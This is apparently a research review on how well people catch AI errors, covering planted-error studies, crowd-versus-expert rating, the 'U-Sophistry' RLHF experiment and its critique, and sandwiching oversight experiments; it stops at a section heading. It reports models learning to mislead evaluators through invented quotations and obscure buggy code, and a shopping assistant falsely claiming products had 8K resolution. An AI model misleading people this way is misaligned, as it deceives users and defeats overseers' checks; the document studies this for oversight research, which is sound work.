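Explanations meant to expose errors can make wrong statements more believable. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a study in which researchers planted errors of the kinds AI systems make when analyzing data, such as leaving out a filter. Ninety online participants saw the resulting statements with citations, with the underlying code or with no explanation. The researchers expected the citations, which highlighted inconsistencies, to make people more doubtful of the wrong statements, but participants tended to rate those statements as more accurate when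 they came with citations.

Planting errors can also help separate persuasion from ignorance, if researchers argue for one particular wrong answer. EndoAI (2026) describes an experiment in which some junior medical students read misleading AI explanations of this kind. The promoted option made up 70% of their wrong answers, compared with 25% in the control group. Students who simply did not know the answer would have spread their mistakes more evenly.

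Because researchers who plant errors know the correct answers, they can also measure how often experts go wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. A study that used the very experienced readers' verdicts as its reference standard would have missed more than half of these errors. Experts are therefore a safer reference standard when they judge a case before seeing the AI's answer.

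### Disagreement that may not be error

Many judgments about conversation have no right answer, unlike judgments about a planted factual error. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) studied such judgments without planting errors. Three experts in communication and a varying number of crowd workers rated 200 text conversations in which one party described a problem and the other offered support. In one set of 50 conversations, some contained a response that the experts called dismissive. In 48% of these, at least one crowd worker interpreted that response as validating the other party's emotions or showing understanding. No two experts split in this way.

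The figure counts conversations in which at least one crowd rater misread a dismissive response, so it overstates how often individual raters did. Each conversation in this set typically had three crowd raters. If each had an independent 20% chance of misreading a dismissive response, at least one would do so in 49% of conversations. The comparison also slightly favors the experts. Kumar and colleagues used the median expert rating to decide which responses were dismissive, so at most one of the three experts could have dissented.

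One of the disputed remarks began "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called it dismissive because it treats a personal trouble as something everyone has. Four crowd workers gave four different readings: validation, understanding, encouragement to say more, and dismissal. Reading it as encouragement looks like a plain mistake, since the experts found no attempt anywhere in the conversation to draw the speaker out. It is less clear whether the remark validates or dismisses, because some people may be comforted to hear that others share their troubles.

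In another of the four sets, the people who received the support had reported how it made them feel, which allows a partial check. Their reports are the natural reference standard if the question is whether a response would make someone feel understood. On six of nine questions, crowd ratings matched these reports better than expert ratings did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues caution that recipients and crowd workers may both have inflated their ratings out of politeness.

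The 48% is therefore not a false acceptance rate, and it does not measure models' errors, because people wrote the supportive responses in that set. Researchers could learn more by showing crowd workers the experts' reasons and asking them to judge again. Workers who had overlooked a detail would probably change their verdict, but those who had understood the remark differently might keep it.

### Tasks in which lay raters kept up

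Lay raters matched experts even in a medical task. Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*, took 975 sentences from abstracts of medical papers, each with two terms marked, and asked whether, according to the sentence, one caused or treated the other. Fifteen crowd workers judged each sentence, but only one expert did. The experts were medical students who had just taken the US licensing examination. Performance was measured by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported relations that are really there) with recall (the share of real relations that raters report) and has a maximum of 1.

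The crowd's combined labels scored 0.907 for causes and 0.966 for treatments, against 0.844 and 0.912 for the students. Only the difference for treatments was statistically significant. Dumitrache and colleagues counted an answer as correct whenever the crowd and the students agreed on it, so they missed errors common to both. They settled the disagreements themselves and removed 47 cases they could not decide.

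The two groups made different mistakes. Students tended to report relations that they knew from medicine to be true but that the sentence did not state. For example, one sentence stated only that someone had been the first to describe the relation between hemophilia and a joint disease, but students marked it as saying that hemophilia causes the disease. Crowd workers were more likely to notice that a sentence mentioned a treatment but miss that the treatment was not for the marked term.

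Much of the crowd's success came from combining judgments. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues followed up on the same sentences in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018). They measured how strongly workers' choices concentrated on each relation and obtained an F1 score of 0.908. The students scored 0.895, which was not significantly different, and a simple majority vote scored 0.847. The published score for one randomly chosen worker is 0.346, but this is probably too low, because the recall and accuracy reported with it imply a score of about 0.68 if the single worker faced the same mix of cases as the others.

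A second, weaker exception comes from *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues, 2024). Nine students of computational linguistics and ten people with a biomedical background checked ten medical claims from Twitter by searching a database of medical articles for evidence. Agreement (kappa) was 0.24 among the lay raters and 0.22 among the experts.

These figures measure agreement within each group, not accuracy. By majority vote, the groups reached the same verdict on eight of the ten claims. On the other two, the experts found supporting evidence and the lay raters called the claim unverifiable, so if the lay raters were wrong, they were too cautious. Working anonymously online may also have lowered the experts' agreement, since the students worked on site.

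### Why expertise mattered in some tasks and not others

Lay raters did best when the information they needed was easy to get. Medical sentences are short, and deciding whether one states a relation mainly requires reading it. Judging the story summaries also required only reading, but the stories were thousands of words long, and many crowd workers apparently did not read them. A chatbot's answer often comes with no source, so a reader has to know the facts already or look them up.

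A small pretest in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) suggests that who notices an error depends on its type. A programmer and two clinical psychologists reviewed a software specification without knowing that it contained planted faults. All three noticed signs of an ethical problem, a surveillance feature with a hard-to-find opt-out. Only the programmer noticed a flaw that would let attackers inject commands into a database. Three people are too few to establish a rule, but a larger study fits the pattern. In *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong*, 77 primary school pupils judged a robot's answers to maths questions, and those who could solve a question themselves were better at spotting the robot's mistakes.

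*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot's answer was wrong, participants who rated themselves more familiar with the subject were less likely to end up with the right answer. Studies that sort raters into lay and expert groups by how they describe themselves could therefore count as experts the people most likely to accept an error.

Combining judgments helps only when most raters are more likely than not to be right. If 15 raters judge independently and each has a 70% chance of recognizing a relation in a sentence, a majority will recognize it 95% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance of noticing an error, as in the 1,000-answer example, a majority will notice it just 21% of the time, so voting does worse than a single rater. This could be why averaging did not bring the crowd's empathy ratings up to the experts' level of agreement. A combined crowd's strong result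 is also weak evidence of how well a person who consults a chatbot alone would judge its answers.

In the two medical studies, raters checked sentences from abstracts and claims from tweets, not answers that a model had written to questions. The studies therefore don't show how well lay raters would judge a fluent, detailed explanation of something false.

### How invented errors differ from a model's own

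Planted errors are useful only to the extent that they resemble the errors models make. Some are too easy to spot, like the flute-playing yoga. Others contradict the rest of the text, whereas a model may repeat its error consistently. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested models as reviewers of scientific manuscripts in which researchers had changed numbers in the abstract or introduction but left the correct ones in the results. A careful reader can find such a contradiction without knowing the field.

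The mistakes people make in their own writing are a poor guide to which errors to plant. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined 620 wrong answers by models, some of which researchers had deliberately induced. Only one fell into any of three categories of error characteristic of human writing, which include wrong units and numbers with too many or too few digits. Models more often replaced a name with another of the same type, such as one Japanese prime minister with another. The swaps that Krishna and colleagues made are fairly realistic by this measure.

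Many real errors are not false facts. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found errors in 251 of 800 exchanges between users and 25 models. In 157 the model contradicted the facts, in 85 it contradicted what the user had written, and in 9 it contradicted something earlier in the conversation. A test that planted only false facts would leave out more than a third of these errors. Omissions are even harder to imitate, because swapping a name or a number in an answer cannot produce one. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe a model that, when asked to compare older and newer studies, offered generic contrasts and missed the main advance in method.

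Raters may also catch planted errors more often than a model's own, because training on human approval tends to remove the errors that raters notice, and planted errors haven't been filtered this way. Misleading explanations written to be persuasive could have the opposite problem and fool raters more often than a model's ordinary errors do. EndoAI notes that the wholly wrong explanations given to the medical students may overstate the effect of ordinary, partly correct ones.

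## Training a model on human approval: does it make wrong answers more convincing?

To find out whether training on human approval makes a model's own mistakes more convincing, researchers have to compare how often people accept its wrong answers before and after that training. Planted errors can't show this because the model didn't make them. Wen and colleagues ran the comparison on two tasks, and their evaluators accepted far more wrong answers after training. Other researchers later found that the models had trained on badly incomplete information, so the cause of the increase is in dispute.

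Wen and colleagues use the term "U-Sophistry" when a model becomes better at convincing people of wrong answers. The "U" stands for "unintended", to distinguish the effect from sophistry that researchers induce on purpose.

### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words). Wen and colleagues kept two of each question's four options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose between them and wrote an argument for its choice. The answer counted as correct was the combined verdict of three to five people who had answered without a time limit.

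The second task used APPS, a set of algorithmic programming problems. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all the supplied tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

Wen and colleagues used two small models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They first trained the models to imitate existing answers or programs, which produced the "before" versions. They then applied reinforcement learning to produce the "after" versions, using two rewards for reading and one for programming.

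The task-specific reward for reading came from a reward model that imitated human verdicts on about 8,500 answers and arguments. The general reward came from a reward model trained on about 38,700 votes from the LMArena leaderboard, then named Chatbot Arena. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the set. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs mostly by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's, close to the 0.63 between one person and another. The correlation was only 0.49 for the full set of tests.

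The reading evaluators were 35 native English speakers from the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The programming evaluators were 10 students with Python experience, mainly studying computer science and electronic engineering. Wen and colleagues started with 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, then dropped those who cheated, were careless or blindly agreed with the model. A less carefully chosen group might have accepted more errors.

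Readers had three minutes per question, with the passage on screen. Programmers had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. All evaluators rated their confidence that the output was right, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, and anything above 50% counted as acceptance. They earned more money for correct verdicts. They did not know which version of the model they were judging, and nobody saw the same question twice.

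### What changed after training

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, going from about 52% to about 50% with the general reward, according to Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), who re-examined the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* After training with the task-specific reward, readers misjudged 58.5% of the answers, more than the 50% they would have misjudged by guessing between two options.

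These figures also allow an estimate of the persuasive-but-wrong share. Approval consists of the wrong outputs that evaluators accept plus the right ones they accept. Their error rate consists of the wrong outputs they accept plus the right ones they reject. Adding the two therefore counts every persuasive error twice and every right output once. If correctness stays the same, then:

Rise in persuasive-but-wrong share = (rise in approval + rise in evaluators' error rate) / 2

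For reading, this gives a rise of (6.0 + 15.6) / 2 = 10.8 points with the task-specific reward and 8.4 points with the general reward. For programming, the rise is about 14 points. A two-point change in correctness would move these estimates by only one point.

The first result is an example of the cancellation described in the first section. Correctness held steady, so the average gap between the evaluators and the reference standard grew by the same 6 points as approval. Persuasive errors rose by almost 11 points, but wrongful rejections of correct answers also rose by about 5 points, which offset nearly half of that increase in the average gap. In the other two comparisons, wrongful rejections hardly changed, so the rise in approval was a fair measure of the rise in persuasive errors.

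### Comparing only questions that both versions got wrong

The false acceptance rates in the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Without this restriction, the rate could have risen just because training removed obvious errors, as it did from 60% to 75% in the earlier example of 1,000 answers. The restriction excludes the 20 questions in that example that the model answers correctly after training. For the remaining 80, raters accept the same 60 wrong answers before and after training, so the rate stays at 75%.

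Each comparison used 250 questions. Wen and colleagues drew 200 of them from questions that the two versions of the model had either both answered correctly or both answered incorrectly, balancing the two kinds. Each false acceptance rate is therefore based on roughly 100 questions. With one verdict per question, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, so rises of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

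The error rate rose for most evaluators, so a few gullible ones don't explain the results either. It rose for 71% of the readers with the task-specific reward, 76% of those with the general reward and 90% of the programmers. The programming result is statistically the weakest (*p* = 0.049, against 0.003 for each of the others), as expected with only ten programmers.

The restriction works especially well for the reading task. Each question had only two options, so any two wrong answers to the same question must be identical. Only the arguments for the wrong answer changed, so the rise in false acceptance must come from them.

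Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had noticeable flaws. Some switched from defending one option to defending the other, and some of the invented evidence was irrelevant or made no sense. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. On a question about redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong option with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

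For programming, the restriction holds the question constant, but the wrong programs from before and after training can still fail in different ways. The reward favored programs that passed the easiest tests, so an evaluator who relies on easy tests will catch fewer of the remaining errors. Wen and colleagues found that wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while some from after training passed all three to five tests. Part of the 18.3-point rise may therefore come from subtle bugs replacing obvious ones.

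Some of the trained model's programs looked better while working worse, so subtler bugs are only part of the explanation. One passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program it replaced. The mistake in the earlier program was in a separate, clearly named function where an evaluator could find it, whereas the later program was a tangle of nested loops and conditions. The trained model's wrong programs were generally harder to read in this way, so evaluators relied more on their own tests.

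Wen and colleagues also repeated the reinforcement learning but rewarded only correct answers, or programs that passed every test, as developers do when they train with verifiable rewards. Correctness improved, and evaluators' false acceptance rose much less than it had under the approval-based rewards, so reinforcement learning itself does not seem to be responsible. The evidence from the reading task is weaker, because the model had no incentive to improve its explanations. They left many evaluators unsure, and an unsure verdict did not count as acceptance.

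### Short of time rather than skill

These evaluators fit neither group in a comparison of lay people and experts. They were competent readers and programmers. The people who set the reference standard for the reading questions had no special knowledge of the passages either, but they had unlimited time.

At 250 words a minute, reading one of the passages takes about 15 minutes. In three minutes an evaluator could read a fifth of it, or search it for a few phrases from the model's argument. Someone who has read the whole text can easily expose an invented quotation, but a hurried reader who fails to find it can't be sure it isn't there. The freelance writers who checked story summaries for Krishna and colleagues did well with even longer texts, but they were free to read them in full.

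The programmers were short of time and could not see the dozens of tests used for the reference standard. They based their verdicts on a handful of tests they had invented.

Wen and colleagues checked whether evaluators had tried less hard with the trained models. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Evaluators therefore did not seem to try less hard, but more convincing errors are harder to find within a fixed time limit.

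A paired count of outputs that these evaluators accepted but that failed the reference standard would accurately count persuasive errors. It would not measure the effect of lacking expertise, since the same people might have caught many of the errors with 15 more minutes. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' ability, so we can't tell from their data how much either one matters. The results could be worse for people who can't program at all, or much better for programmers who have several hours.

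### What the models could see during training

Chandna and colleagues wanted to build on the experiment, but when they reran the code for the reading task, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of the questions. The pre-reinforcement-learning model released by Wen and colleagues already chose B 88.5% of the time. Chandna and colleagues looked for the reason and found two problems with the information available during training.

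First, the code cut the passages to 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened texts, and estimated that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened ones. Second, the reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, without the passage, so they could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. When a model cannot work out the right answer and the reward model cannot check it, the model has little way to earn more reward except by sounding convincing.

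Chandna and colleagues say that the original paper does not mention these features. An appendix table does list the models' inputs, and the passage is not among them, but the text never discusses its absence. A reader would reasonably have taken "a standard RLHF pipeline" to mean that the models could read the passage they were answering questions about.

The critics then retrained a model with the general reward. With the original code, the reward rose while accuracy slipped, as before. Next they gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

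The critics had made several changes at once, so they also ran a version with the newer model and prompts but with the text missing again. Accuracy stayed near 50%, so the missing text seems to explain why the original model failed to learn the task. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. This fits poorly with the critics' summary, which blames the original pattern entirely on the missing text. The choice of model or prompts must also have mattered.

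Chandna and colleagues count a model as exploiting its reward when the reward goes up and accuracy goes down. By that definition, the problem disappeared in both of their new versions. But the definition does not cover the human study's main finding, that people accepted more wrong answers while accuracy stayed about the same. A model stuck at 50% accuracy could still be learning to write more persuasive arguments. Only human evaluators could settle this, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

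The model that reached 72% accuracy still answers 28% of the questions wrongly, and nobody has measured how convincing those answers are. Suppose the share of wrong answers that people accept rose as much as in the original experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Accepted wrong answers would still fall from about 24% of all answers (51% times 46.7%) to about 20% (28% times 70.2%). Better training would then have reduced the number of persuasive errors, but the remaining errors would be harder to catch.

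The problems with the programming task were milder. The code truncated about 35% of the prompts, and its 384-token limit on programs may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

### The reply, and what survives

The original researchers replied in December 2025, when the critique first appeared. They said they had deliberately built flawed rewards into the experiment to imitate flawed human supervision, and had neither instructed the models to deceive people nor rewarded deception as such. They said they had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because people with limited time can't check a long article either. They added that shortened texts are common in popular training software and that many companies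 lack the computing power to train on long ones.

This is a fair defense against the charge of deliberately producing deception, but a weaker defense of the experiment as an example of ordinary practice. The people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model worked without a time limit, and in that earlier experiment a tool checked the quotations against the passage. The reward model learned to imitate their verdicts without access to the evidence behind them. It also had less information than the evaluators in the human study, who could at least read the passage.

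The critique doesn't invalidate the measurement. People accepted these models' wrong answers more often after the models were trained, and in the reading task they were judging the same wrong answers with different arguments. This supports the conclusion that a model rewarded by a judge who can't check the facts may learn arguments that also persuade people who could check them but have little time. That conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

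Researchers don't yet know how often ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing, or by how much. Chandna and colleagues think the published figures are probably much higher than normal training would produce. But they accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and that misleading behavior has already appeared in commercial systems trained on users' ratings.

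The dispute also affects a secondary result. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It works almost perfectly on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own models. They took this as evidence that unintended sophistry differs from the intended kind. Their models' unusual training makes the comparison harder to interpret, but the result still shows that a detector can succeed on one kind of misleading model and fail on another.

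### Human studies since 2025

Later human studies have measured related effects, but none of those described here compares false acceptance before and after training. The closest is *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained shopping assistants based on Llama 3. It bears directly on the dispute because the assistants could see every product's specifications, while the customers had to ask for them.

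Liang and colleagues trained two assistants on ratings from a larger language model that played the customer. For one assistant, the model gave its ratings right after the conversation. For the other, it gave them after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase. Then 200 people used one assistant or the other to shop for a product that had to meet a stated requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution.

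| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

In the last row, buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and buying a suitable product scores up to 1, with the maximum for the lowest available price. People were about equally satisfied with the two assistants until they learned what they had bought. Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that the assistants were equally good.

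In one example, the assistant trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The assistant had access to the true specifications, so a lack of information can't explain the false claim. But this study also used a judge who could not check the facts when rating, so it does not show what happens when raters are well informed. No one tested the untrained assistant on people, and the table compares two ways of training, not a model before and after training. In simulations with Llama 2, satisfaction rose and actual benefit fell as training on immediate ratings continued.

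*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares models before and after RLHF, but it measures their language rather than people's ability to catch errors. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. In a shopping task, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). These could make an error more persuasive, but the ratings don't show how many wrong answers people would have believed.

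*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training can make models more persuasive about politics, using conversations with 76,977 British adults. The researchers trained a reward model to predict changes of opinion, had a chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open models, this method moved opinions by a further 2.32 percentage points. Training the models to imitate successful conversations had no significant effect. Across the study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

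Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found nearly the reverse in a study of 835 Americans. Training a small model to imitate persuasive arguments increased its effect on readers by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added only 0.03, which was not significant. The methods differ too much for the two results to contradict each other directly. Hackenburg and colleagues used their reward model to choose among finished replies and left the chatbot unchanged, while Dalmiere and colleagues adjusted a model that they had already trained on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests.

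In both experiments the researchers tried to make models persuasive, whereas U-Sophistry is supposed to arise unintentionally. They also measured changes of opinion on questions that have no reference standard, such as whether the United States should ban fossil fuels, so a reader who changed sides had not necessarily accepted an error.

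## Sandwiching experiments: non-experts helped by a model, checked against experts

The evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had to find the model's mistakes without its help. Other research studies whether people who know less than a model can get reliable answers by questioning it. Researchers compare the results with what experts would have achieved, so this work also measures a gap between non-experts and experts, but in accuracy rather than approval. That gap can shrink even when non-experts catch fewer of the model's errors.

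### The design and its gaps

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed the design and named it sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. They then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. In one of Cotra's examples, software engineers train a model to write short programs, and people who can't code then try to match the result by another process. In another, people who speak only English or only French try, perhaps with a dictionary, to train a translation model as well as bilingual people can.

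The non-experts stand in for people overseeing models that no expert can check, as in the proposal by Bowkis and colleagues. They must therefore work without expert help, and the experts check the result only at the end. In the comments on Cotra's post, one reader insisted that the experts and their data stay out of training completely, and Cotra agreed. Cotra also accepted the reader's warning that the resulting work might merely look good to human supervisors.

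A sandwiching experiment can measure the gap between experts and unaided non-experts, and the gap between experts and non-experts helped by the model. The first gap minus the second is the improvement from the model's help.

Researchers usually judge a method by how small the gap between non-experts and experts becomes with the model's help. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) did this for website planning in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. Their system asked users a series of simple questions and turned the answers into a requirements document. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the documents met 55% of the intended requirements, compared with 36% after an ordinary conversation. But another language model played the users, so the test is weak evidence of what people would overlook. The score also counts only how many intended requirements a document meets, so mistaken additions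 don't lower it.

### The 2022 experiment

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of Cotra's proposal, run at the AI company Anthropic. The test is now mainly of historical interest because the model, a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, was much weaker than current ones.

The experiment used two sets of four-option questions. The first, MMLU, consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of which require specialized knowledge. The second, QuALITY, consists of reading comprehension questions that Wen and colleagues also used later. Participants had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story, so they needed the model to find the relevant parts.

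Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each of two tasks, MMLU and QuALITY. They excluded one person from each group who, without help, scored far above the model (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) and so was too skilled to count as a non-expert in this design. The remaining four people per task answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it. They could ask the model anything and restart the conversation at any time.

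No experts took part. The reference standard was an answer key, and the expert scores are published estimates. The MMLU estimate is a guess at what a committee of experts would score. The QuALITY figure comes from people without a time limit, so the gap between their score and the participants' scores measures the effect of time rather than training.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
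| Non-experts alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Non-experts with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Gap between experts and non-experts alone | 32.8 points | 44.9 points |
| Gap between experts and non-experts with the model | 14.6 points | 16.7 points |
| Improvement | 18.2 points | 28.2 points |

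People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, and the model's help closed more than half of the gap on both tasks. Bowman and colleagues considered this encouraging but not good enough for high-stakes use. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident and plausible, because they knew too little to check them.

The model's help also raised participants' average confidence, from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. On MMLU, participants went from slightly underconfident when working alone to slightly overconfident with the model.

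Many of the remaining errors were made with high confidence. Bowman and colleagues also combined the four participants' answers to each question, giving more weight to confident ones. The combined answers were wrong on 22 of the 100 MMLU questions. Combined confidence reached its maximum of 99% on 84 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right, so about 16 of the 22 errors had maximum confidence. On QuALITY, about 11 of 14 errors did. This method exaggerates the group's certainty because it multiplies the participants' probabilities together, but a supervisor who rechecked only the answers with lower combined confidence would still have missed most of the errors.

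### Answering what they know and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues attributed some of the success to how participants questioned the model. Some asked for specific facts before asking for an answer. Others presented each option as a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation each time to expose inconsistencies.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the transcripts and offered a simpler explanation for the gains on MMLU. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. They sent the model an average of 4.52 messages on questions they got right and 5.60 on questions they got wrong. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.61 and 5.80. If cross-examining the model had produced the gains, one might expect longer conversations to lead to more right answers.

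The message counts are weak evidence on their own. People ask more questions when a problem is hard, and they get more hard problems wrong even if the questioning helps. But a rough calculation shows that simple deference could account for the whole gain on MMLU. Suppose participants know some of the answers and guess among four options on the rest. To score 57.2% alone, they must know about 43% of the answers:

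Share known = (57.2% − 25%) / 75% ≈ 43%

If they now copy the model's answer whenever they would have guessed, and the model is right on 57.2% of those questions, then:

Accuracy with deference = 43% + (57% × 57.2%) ≈ 75.6%

The participants scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that the model does equally well on questions people know and questions they don't. The model probably does worse on questions people don't know, so skillful questioning may have helped somewhat.

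On QuALITY, however, the same calculation gives about 72%, almost five points below the actual score, and Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between the number of messages and accuracy. They point out that people who haven't read a story can't know the answers in advance, so deferring only when unsure would have helped little. But participants could check the model by asking it for a quotation and searching the story for it.

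People who defer to a model in this way are not protected from errors outside their own knowledge. Under the assumptions of the MMLU calculation, participants would catch the 43% of the model's errors that fall within their knowledge and accept the other 57%. If the model's accuracy rose to 90%, their combined accuracy would rise to about 94%, but they would still accept 57% of its errors. If the model also learned everything the participants knew, they would accept all of its remaining errors, because those errors would all lie outside their knowledge.

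### How accuracy and false acceptance can rise together

The gap in accuracy between non-experts and experts can shrink without the number of hidden errors falling, as a larger example shows. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. Non-experts first see only the answers and accept or reject each one. They then discuss each answer with the model and judge it again. Experts judge every answer correctly.

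| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 800) | 480 | 720 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 200) | 120 | 60 |
| Correct verdicts (of 1,000) | 600 | 780 |
| Accuracy gap between experts and non-experts | 40 points | 22 points |
| False acceptance rate | 40% | 70% |
| Persuasive-but-wrong share | 8% | 14% |

The discussion makes non-experts more accurate, so it succeeds by the usual measure of sandwiching. But they also accept 140 wrong answers, up from 80. They have become more willing to accept the model's answers in general, which raises their accuracy because most of its answers are right.

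With *e* for the model's error rate, the change in accuracy is:

Change in accuracy = (1 − *e*) × (fall in false rejection rate) − *e* × (rise in false acceptance rate)

In the example, both rates change by 30 points. The fall in false rejection adds 24 points to accuracy and the rise in false acceptance subtracts only 6, so accuracy improves by 18 points. As with the average gap, the imbalance grows as the model becomes more accurate.

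The non-experts in the example would be right 80% of the time if they accepted every answer without reading it, compared with 78% after the discussion, but their false acceptance rate would be 100%. A sandwiching experiment therefore needs to compare its participants with people who copy the model's answers, and to report results separately for the questions the model got wrong.

### Questions that few participants could answer

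Recchia and colleagues ran two studies with questions chosen so that participants would rarely know the answers. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand. The participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

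Participants first gave a probability for each option, then questioned the model and gave new probabilities. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but this was still significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's original answers.

Recchia and colleagues report that participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. Combining this with the overall accuracy gives approximate results for questions the model originally got right and for those it got wrong.

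| | Model originally right | Model originally wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 576 | 192 | 768 |
| Participants right | about 473 | 72 | about 545 |
| Participants' accuracy | 82% | 38% | 71% |

On the questions the model had got wrong, 120 of the 192 participants failed to favor the right answer. If none was undecided, the false acceptance rate was 62.5% and the persuasive-but-wrong share was 15.6% of all answers. Participants also rejected about 103 right answers, or 13.4% of the total. They therefore agreed with the model's original answer about 77% of the time, and that answer was right 75% of the time. These two figures differ by only about 2 points because the right answers participants rejected nearly offset the wrong ones they accepted.

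Questioning the model increased participants' belief in its wrong answers, though by less than it increased their belief in its right ones. Recchia and colleagues measured the change in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds a person gives an answer. The average change toward the model's answer was 1.51 when the model was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who began at 50% would end at about 82% in the first case and 69% in the second. So overall accuracy and belief in the model's errors both rose, as in the example of 1,000 questions.

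Of the 72 successes, 32 had little to do with catching an error. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation after giving the wrong one before the study. The other 12 involved such things as entering the wrong choice by mistake or learning nothing useful from the model. In the remaining 40 successes, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. Questioning of this kind therefore succeeded in about a fifth of the 192 cases. It may work less well on models that are wrong but consistent.

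Half of the participants had also read short arguments by the model for both options before questioning it. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73%, compared with 69% for the others). But they were more often right on questions where the model's original answer was wrong, and Recchia and colleagues found no corresponding drop in accuracy where it was right. This result is promising because it concerns the errors that matter here, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

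### Online research that increased confidence in errors

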